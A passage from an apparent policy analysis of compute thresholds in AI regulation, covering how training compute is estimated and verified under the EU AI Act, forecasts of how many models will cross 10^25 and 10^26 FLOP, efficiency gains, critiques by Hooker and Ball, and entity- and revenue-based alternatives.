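The last row describes Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Erben and colleagues give a figure of 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts. The simple formula gives a figure only about 6% lower, because long texts made up a small part of Llama's training. The error would be larger for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

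The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should include only those. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold for systemic risk. Counting all 600 billion parameters would wrongly give 5.4×10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

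A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance. To do the same, outsiders need to know the model's size and the amount of training data, which companies may treat as trade secrets.

### Counting by hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

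Suppose a developer runs 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 70 days is about 6.05 million seconds. The total is 16,000 × (6.05×10^6) × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure as for the largest model in the table. At 30% utilisation, the total would be about 2.9×10^25 FLOP.

A chip's peak speed depends on the format in which it stores numbers. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that uses the wrong peak speed can get its compute estimate wrong by a factor of two. The European Commission counts operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers therefore reaches the threshold in about half the time, after the same number of operations.

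Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it cannot easily separate operations that count from those that do not when both run on the same chips. The parameter method can assign operations to each stage of training, but only if the developer discloses more.

For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods' estimates differed by an average factor of about 1.4. Heim and Koessler think the choice of method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 is about three months of growth.

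For a developer close to the threshold, whether the duties apply can depend on the method used. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and combine them. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study but the harmonic mean in its annex. If one method gave 0.85×10^25 FLOP and the other 1.19×10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.006×10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean 0.992×10^25, just below it. Few developers will fall in so narrow a gap, but a regulator that adopted this proposal would have to choose which mean to use.

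The Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that honestly reports 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17×10^25. Providers must also document their assumptions, which the Commission can examine in close cases.

### What goes into the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used in training. Under the Act's preamble, this total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment.

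Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe the effects of pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to measure again every time they adjusted a model. The second argument is weaker now. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in post-training to improve its reasoning, and they recommend counting post-training too.

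Erben and colleagues count other computation toward the total if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Similar techniques are now emerging in the training of language models.

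To limit paperwork, the study proposes letting developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of total compute. A regulator could still ask developers to count them, because a technique that uses little compute can have a large effect on what a model can do.

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research that only informed staff. Without that exception, a laboratory that experimented widely before training a small model could exceed the threshold because of work that never became part of the model.

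#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples that the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

This rule can move a model across the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate ten trillion tokens, and kept one trillion of them as part of the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it requires a forward pass but no backward pass. Generating the ten trillion tokens therefore took 2 × (4×10^11) × 10^13 = 8×10^24 FLOP. Adding the 6.3×10^24 for training gives 1.43×10^25, above the EU threshold. If the same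 data were publicly accessible, the total would stay at 6.3×10^24.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, just as they would exclude the effort of writing a textbook. They point out that auditors may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model produced them, and that the share of discarded samples varies widely. The Commission's rule follows the Act's preamble more closely, but it depends on developers keeping honest records.

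#### Merged and distilled models

Developers can also combine the weights of several models. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined weights. Erben and colleagues do the same for most merged models, but count any shared starting point only once. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the largest component. If a developer combined ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each this way, the Commission's approach would give about 10^26, while theirs would give 10^25. They argue that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, but concede that a developer could use this exception to hide compute.

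Distillation is treated more leniently, as neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher. Developer E's total therefore stays around 5×10^24 FLOP even if training the teacher took a hundred times as much. Including the teacher's compute would make the total a better guide to the student's abilities, but a start-up that buys access to another company's model usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train it.

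### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified model, and so legally responsible for it, only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A medical software firm that fine-tuned the model with 10^22 FLOP would use less than a thousandth of that. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, the threshold would be 2.1×10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of new data.

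If the downstream developer does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models. A developer can therefore face heavier duties because it lacks this information. For example, a firm that modified Llama with 5×10^24 FLOP would be below the cutoff if it knew or could estimate Llama's training compute, but above it otherwise.

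A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. If the original poses systemic risk, the firm must also meet the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet this test and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule protects small downstream developers, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 greatly improved its base model but took only about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done that training, it would have fallen below the one-third threshold.

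### Where 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The Commission has explained the lowest of the three figures in most detail. The AI Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. To convert this into compute, the Commission examined eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose 10^23.

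The Commission had first proposed a lower threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation paper with the final text. The Commission explained that some of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it decided were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Removing them from the sample raised the threshold tenfold.

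Besides meeting the compute threshold, a general-purpose model must be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. The Commission doesn't count a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Developers C, D and E all exceed 10^23, so if they offered language models with broad abilities in the EU, those models would normally count as general-purpose, but none reaches the threshold for systemic risk.

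The result does not always match the Act's reference to a billion parameters. One of the Commission's examples had 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the 10^23 threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table falls below that threshold because it was trained on far less text.

The threshold of 10^25 is in the AI Act itself, which the EU's legislators agreed on in December 2023. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think the legislators probably chose the figure to capture the leading models of the time. The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. In their 2025 study, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that the regulator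 could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested roughly the same threshold a few months earlier. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of tests in which experts tried to provoke unwanted behavior. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

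The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to cover that gap. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was well above the EU threshold but would have needed more than two and a half times as much compute to reach the American one.

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, Hooker objected that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning, but think a threshold's purpose can justify it. If a regulator aims to examine the few most advanced models, it can set the threshold to capture only as many as its staff can examine. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce expertise, but it does not show that models become dangerous at that threshold, and no scaling law identifies an amount of compute at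 which they do.

### Checking a developer's figure

The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the model's compute, because later training could take it over the threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI chips, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on what developers report about themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether a reported compute figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

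The simplest check that Erben and colleagues propose is to compare the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate. They would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a violation, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This check would catch large errors but not a developer that reported 1.5×10^25 as 9×10^24.

Regulators can also estimate training compute from energy records. Suppose each of the 16,000 chips in the earlier example uses one kilowatt, including its share of cooling. Over 70 days they would use about 27 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported only 9×10^24 FLOP, training at the same efficiency should have used about 6 gigawatt-hours, and the regulator could ask what the rest of the electricity was for. A determined developer could falsify the energy records too, but would have to keep several sets of figures consistent.

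Cloud companies could supply evidence that does not come from the developer. They already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of a training run. These records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer splits its work between several suppliers. Erben and colleagues note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments to cooperate or companies to volunteer the information.

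Cloud companies could help regulators find undeclared training runs by verifying the identity of their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and, for suspected serious offenders, satellite images. Such a register is feasible while few organisations own enough chips to cross the threshold.

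A model that does much better on standard tests than others with the same reported compute can also raise suspicion that its developer understated the total. The developer may instead have found a more efficient training method or distilled a stronger model, so Erben and colleagues would treat an unusual result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

Monitoring built into chips could eventually give stronger assurance, but the necessary technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote. Employees can already report violations, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Staff at a laboratory or cloud company may know about a hidden training run that no outside estimate would reveal.

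## Why fixed compute thresholds go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide over time to which models need scrutiny, even if every developer reports its training compute accurately. More developers can afford to cross the threshold each year, so it covers a growing number of models that are far behind the leaders. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so new models below the threshold come to match older models above it.

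### How many models will cross the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). Kumar and Manning took past releases from a public dataset of notable AI models, built scenarios for how future releases would be distributed by training compute, and counted those above each threshold.

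A month later, Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the dataset, published its own projections. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models are distributed over smaller amounts of compute as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 rises from about 10 by 2026 to 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 total is 61 if investment stalls once companies finish the computing clusters already under construction, and 528 if investment booms and spreads across more developers. Each scenario also has an 80% interval for uncertainty about chips, training times and the spread of compute across models.

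Epoch AI's median path implies roughly 150 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, about the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts use the same dataset, so their agreement on rapid growth is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. When Epoch AI tested its method on past data, its predictions of the number of new models were off by an average of five at two years ahead and 8.5 at five years ahead. The yearly counts in that test were much smaller than the hundreds now forecast, so these errors don't show that the forecast is precise.

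Epoch AI's list up to mid-2025 contains 33 publicly disclosed models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also reach that threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the count at around 20 at the end of 2024. If the total kept growing by 13 every six months, it would reach about 124 by the end of 2028. That falls within the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval, and both forecasts predict that growth will accelerate.

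There is less evidence on 10^26. Only two models on the list have estimates above it: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5×10^26. The forecast was for ten such models by 2026. The list neither confirms nor refutes that forecast, because it stops halfway through 2025 and gives no figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

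The totals also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are one entry. A law that treated every significant variant as a separate model would cover more models. The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. A company can use one safety framework for all its models, so the work of writing frameworks will grow more slowly than the number of models. But testing has to be repeated for each model. Kumar and Manning's interval implies about 20 to 78 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP between mid-2025 and the end of 2028, while the AI Security Institute does about 15 evaluations a year.

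Falling costs will help more developers cross the threshold. At the rate Erben and colleagues cite, a run that cost $100 million in computing in 2023 would cost about $22 million in 2028. The supply of chips is also growing. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Whether a longer list of covered models is a problem depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want to cover every model that could cause a particular harm, the list should grow, because training methods improve and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 should be at least as capable as one trained with the same amount in 2025. But if they want scarce experts to examine models with new abilities, most of the additions will distract those experts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, projects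 that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025 if current trends continue. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then use less than a thousandth as much compute as the largest.

### Less compute for the same ability

Developers improve algorithmic efficiency when they find better training methods, model designs or data that produce the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the amount needed after t years is:

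C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute required to produce it falls threefold a year. Training a model with that ability would take 3.3×10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1×10^25 after two and 3.7×10^24 after three. By the third year, such a model would be well below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though the ability would be no less dangerous.

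The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which compounds to roughly 6 to 150 times over three years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6×10^24 | 6.7×10^23 | 1.4 years |

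Developer D, the university consortium, trained its model with 6×10^24 FLOP. At the middle rate of efficiency improvement, a run of that size could match an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP after about two and a half years. It would take 1.7 years at the fastest rate in the range and 4.8 years at the slowest. A regulator that wanted to lower its threshold as efficiency improved would therefore not know how fast to do so. The estimates also describe general performance, and the compute needed for one dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

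Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at about 3×10^24 FLOP, a seventh as much, and its score on an index of model quality within about ten percentage points of GPT-4o's. If V3 was as capable as the original GPT-4, the compute required fell sevenfold in 21 months, or about threefold a year. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but this one illustrates the legal problem, because GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and V3 is below it.

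### Distillation, reuse and reasoning

A developer that starts from an existing model can use much less compute than it would need to train from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar kinds of reuse can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten, and recommend that regulators allow for this when they calculate a model's total compute. Developer E's distilled model, at 5×10^24 FLOP, would then count as up to 5×10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one. Developer D's model would stay at 6×10^24 if it was trained from scratch. The adjustment could therefore distinguish a start-up with a powerful teacher model from a university consortium without one, which no threshold on raw compute can do.

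It would not be easy to apply, because the regulator would have to know that E used a teacher, and the tenfold figure is an upper estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such figures come from experiments not designed to measure savings. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's legislature included distilled models in its frontier law but removed them in March 2026.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a developer could get the benefit of a 10^26 FLOP run with 2.4×10^25 FLOP. Merging existing models can take even less compute. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI merged open-weight models into one that did better on benchmarks than any of the originals. The European Commission addresses merging by counting the compute behind all the merged weights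 toward the total, which works if the developer can find out how much compute the original models used.

Reasoning models raise a different problem because they gain ability after training. A developer or user can increase inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a query, by having the model work through a longer chain of reasoning or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, even larger increases in inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

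Suppose a query to developer B's model, trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, costs one cent. On this estimate, a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP, whose queries also normally cost one cent, might give an equally good answer for $1 to $10. Few companies could offer that to millions of people for everyday questions, but the price is trivial for someone who needs only one very good answer. A threshold on training compute is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can get from a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that inference triggers no duties under the AI Act, the revoked US executive order or Britain's emerging code of practice.

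Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that training compute remains informative because, for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute tends to perform better. If so, the models with the largest training runs are still the most likely to reach a new ability first, but the size of those runs is less useful for predicting how soon others will follow. Inference is also growing quickly. In a November 2026 entry in its series, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

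Distributed training splits one run between several sites but leaves the total number of operations about the same, so a law that counts all the compute used in training would still cover the model. However, more groups could reach high compute without owning a large data centre, for instance if several universities pooled their machines, and no single data centre's records would show the full run. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in Transformer, still considers a secret frontier run very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars while lying to the government and risking discovery. That argument depends on cost, so it will become weaker as prices fall.

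### Hooker's and Ball's criticisms

Hooker (2024) disputes the assumption behind every compute threshold, that more training compute means more risk. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship changes, that risk does not always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore what developers do after training. Some small models are harmful while some large ones are harmless, and a regulator cannot fix this by choosing a better number, because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing.

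Her objection is strongest against a law that uses compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. It is weaker where compute only triggers tests, although distillation and inference-time compute make it more likely that a dangerous model will never reach the threshold.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball argues that a compute threshold gives companies another reason to reduce their use of compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. The savings spread as researchers publish their methods and employees change jobs. Stricter duties for larger banks also distort some decisions, but companies generally want to grow, which limits their incentive to stay below a size threshold. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, says that developers may optimise models to stay below a threshold without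 making them any less dangerous.

If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, Ball argues, the law will cover only the largest companies, which he says already take safety seriously and test their models. He expects smaller developers to soon reach the same abilities with less compute, so the law will do little for safety. If regulators leave the threshold alone, it will eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, though he would accept reporting requirements at the frontier. He recommends adapting existing law and developing voluntary standards for evaluating models instead.

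The incentive argument explains the behaviour of small developers better than that of the leaders. Leading companies have mostly used efficiency gains to train more capable models, not equally capable ones more cheaply, and in Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Ball's dilemma is harder to answer. A threshold that follows the frontier cannot contain an ability once others can reproduce it, but it can still give defenders a few months' warning. Ball also based his judgment of the costs partly on the lack of visible harm from advanced AI in 2024, a premise weakened by the incidents that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2026.

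### The case for a rough filter

Transformer grants that compute is a crude measure of risk but argues that the alternatives are worse. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be too expensive for many start-ups. Other measures, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, are often available only after release.

The number of models is a reason to use a filter. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. At 15 evaluations a year, examining all of them would take more than 21 years, while examining only the 33 it listed above 10^25 FLOP would take just over two. Even a regulator with several times the staff would need some way to choose which models to examine.

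The choice is less stark than Transformer suggests. A regulator could start with the cheap screening that Mougan and colleagues recommend, which at $20,000 per model would cost about $6.5 million for all 324. This would catch some distilled or unusually efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but only if the screening can detect the relevant danger.

The argument about start-ups also does not apply to Ball, who does not want to test every model. His proposal would make testing voluntary, even for frontier developers. The objection to it is that abilities such as helping with a biological weapon are too serious to leave to a company's discretion, and that a rough filter limits how many companies are legally required to look for them. This objection does not extend to racial bias or non-consensual sexual imagery, for which Transformer itself considers compute thresholds poorly suited.

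### Ways to update a threshold

Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They identify three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and agencies may lack expertise. They propose reviews on a predictable timetable, run by a competent body, and a clause stating the law's purpose. Such a clause might allow updated rules to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. An agency could then lower the threshold to cover efficient new models, but not to regulate ordinary chatbots.

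A scheduled review doesn't update a threshold unless someone acts on it. California's frontier law, SB 53, requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If the reassessments leave the 10^26 threshold in place, the forecast of 45 to 148 models above it by the end of 2028 still applies.

Regulators can act faster if the statute lets them change the threshold themselves. The European Commission can do so through delegated acts, without a new statute. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the threshold from January 2027. However, regulators may not use this power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold of 10^25, but that it had made no commitment by April 2026. Tens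 of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

Raising the threshold once also only delays the problem. Moving it from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the number of models Kumar and Manning forecast above the threshold for 2028 by about half. Epoch AI expects models above 10^27 to start appearing about a year later than those above 10^26, but still expects more than 100 of them by 2030. If the largest runs grow 4.6 times a year, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold every 18 months to keep it at the same distance from the frontier.

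A relative threshold makes that adjustment automatically. It covers models trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest run to date, such as a tenth. The table compares the number of models above fixed thresholds with the number a relative threshold would capture. The figure for 10^27 is from Epoch AI, and the others are Kumar and Manning's forecasts.

| Threshold | Models captured |
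|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Fixed at 10^27 | More than 100 in total by 2030 |
| About a third of the largest run | About 7 a year |
| A tenth of the largest run | About 15 a year |
| About a thirtieth of the largest run | About 22 a year |

Fifteen models a year is close to what the AI Security Institute has managed, so a regulator could plan its staffing around a relative threshold. That figure is uncertain, however, because in Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute is 11 in the median case, 3 if investment stalls and 56 if it booms. A regulator could also rank models, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) does when it defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

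A relative threshold is harder for developers to predict, because one company's training run can change everyone else's duties. Before Grok-3, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5×10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold of a tenth of the largest run would have been 5×10^24. Grok-3's release in February 2025 would have raised it to 4.6×10^25, exempting a new model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4o (about 3.8×10^25) that would have been covered the day before. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret. Announcing changes once a year would give developers time to plan, but the threshold would be slightly out of date.

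The more serious weakness of a relative threshold is that it can exempt dangerous models. If the largest training run grew 4.6 times a year from Grok-3's level, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would reach 9.7×10^26 FLOP by February 2027. New models the size of A's and B's would then be exempt, even if nobody had found a defence against their most dangerous abilities. A relative threshold limits the regulator's workload by exempting models that fall behind the largest, but efficiency gains make new models trained with the same compute more capable every year.

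Legislators can account for efficiency gains by using performance instead of compute to decide which models a law covers. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. That would have included efficient models regardless of the compute used to train them, but the number of covered models would have grown quickly, and developers might have had to run tests to find out whether the law applied to them. The legislature dropped the clause. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it.

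A law can also use different thresholds for different duties. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiers of requirements, with exemptions for models that have proved safe over months of use or have fallen out of use. A law could use a relative threshold to select the 15 or so new models a year that receive a full examination, and a fixed one to require every developer above it to report serious incidents. New models the size of A's and B's would eventually no longer need the examination, but their developers would still have to report serious incidents to the regulator.

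## Thresholds based on the developer, the model's capabilities or its reach

A law can use criteria other than training compute to decide whom to regulate. Entity-based thresholds use a feature of the developer, usually its revenue or its spending on AI research. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do in tests, and reach thresholds depend on how many people use it. A company can budget its research spending before it trains anything, but a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists, and its users can't be counted until it is released.

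### Research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier rules should apply to companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing AI for a wide range of intellectual tasks in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they note that a legislature could count only spending on computing. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems.

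Part of their argument repeats Ball's 2024 criticism of compute thresholds. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold based on OpenAI's total research spending would not have depended on the size of any one model.

The rest of the argument is that rules that apply only to models above a compute threshold could miss dangers that do not come from a single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that oversees them. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens might work with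 a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Many banking rules apply to the bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers are similar, because they keep changing their systems and have to defend them against new attacks. US law regulates drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after the manufacturer has shipped it.

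Regulating the company also avoids disputes about when a modified model counts as a new one. The law could require each covered developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities in its models. The developer would also report major decisions between these reports, whether it described them as releasing a model, updating one or adding software.

A law can also regulate a whole company because of a model it has trained. For instance, it could require any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to protect its research secrets as well as that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

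A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, for example four companies that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the tests in banking regulation for whether companies are under common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

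Deciding which spending counts is harder. An engineer might work on both a general-purpose model and an advertising system, and the developer's accountants would divide her salary between them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules, such as leaving out discarded branches of development, would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. A spending threshold therefore needs detailed accounting rules, as a compute threshold does.

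A $1 billion threshold can also miss a large training run. At 2023 prices, a run of 2×10^26 FLOP cost about $200 million in computing. A laboratory that spent less than $800 million on everything else that year would be exempt, and falling prices will let laboratories train larger models within the same budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the leading companies would still need rules of their own, because new dangers would continue to appear at those companies.

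### Revenue

Companies already record their revenue for tax authorities and investors, so a regulator can check it more easily than training compute. But revenue measures past commercial success, and a company can release a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that revenue is the better basis for exempting small developers. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would benefit from such an exemption. Their main point is that even a small company must spend a lot to build a competitive model. A start-up may raise $100 million because it needs that much to compete with larger firms, so a threshold based on training cost or compute would treat it as one of them. A company with high revenue, by contrast, can afford lawyers and auditors.

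Appenzeller and Perault also argue that regulators cannot reliably assign a cost to a model that several developers helped to build. DeepSeek, for example, made a 70-billion-parameter model by training Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while the research behind the examples cost millions of dollars. Including all the related research at both companies would bring the total closer to $1 billion. The model's cost could therefore vary by a factor of about a million, depending on what the regulator counted.

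This is a good objection to thresholds based on the cost of a single model. It has less force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which adds up what one company spends in a year without tracing each model's costs back to other companies.

Revenue also has little to do with how dangerous a model is, so a revenue threshold would cover developer C, the retailer, but exempt B and any well-funded laboratory that gave away its model's weights. Counting only revenue from AI would exempt C, but a company that adds AI to an existing product would then have to decide how much of the product's price to attribute to the AI.

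The results depend heavily on the threshold. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal that used $5 million, which they say would cover many start-ups. They are more favourable to a Texas proposal of $100 billion and to the $550 billion cutoff in a congressional competition bill. None of the five hypothetical developers would reach $100 billion, even A, which has $20 billion in revenue and the largest training run. A threshold that high would protect start-ups but could exempt established frontier laboratories.

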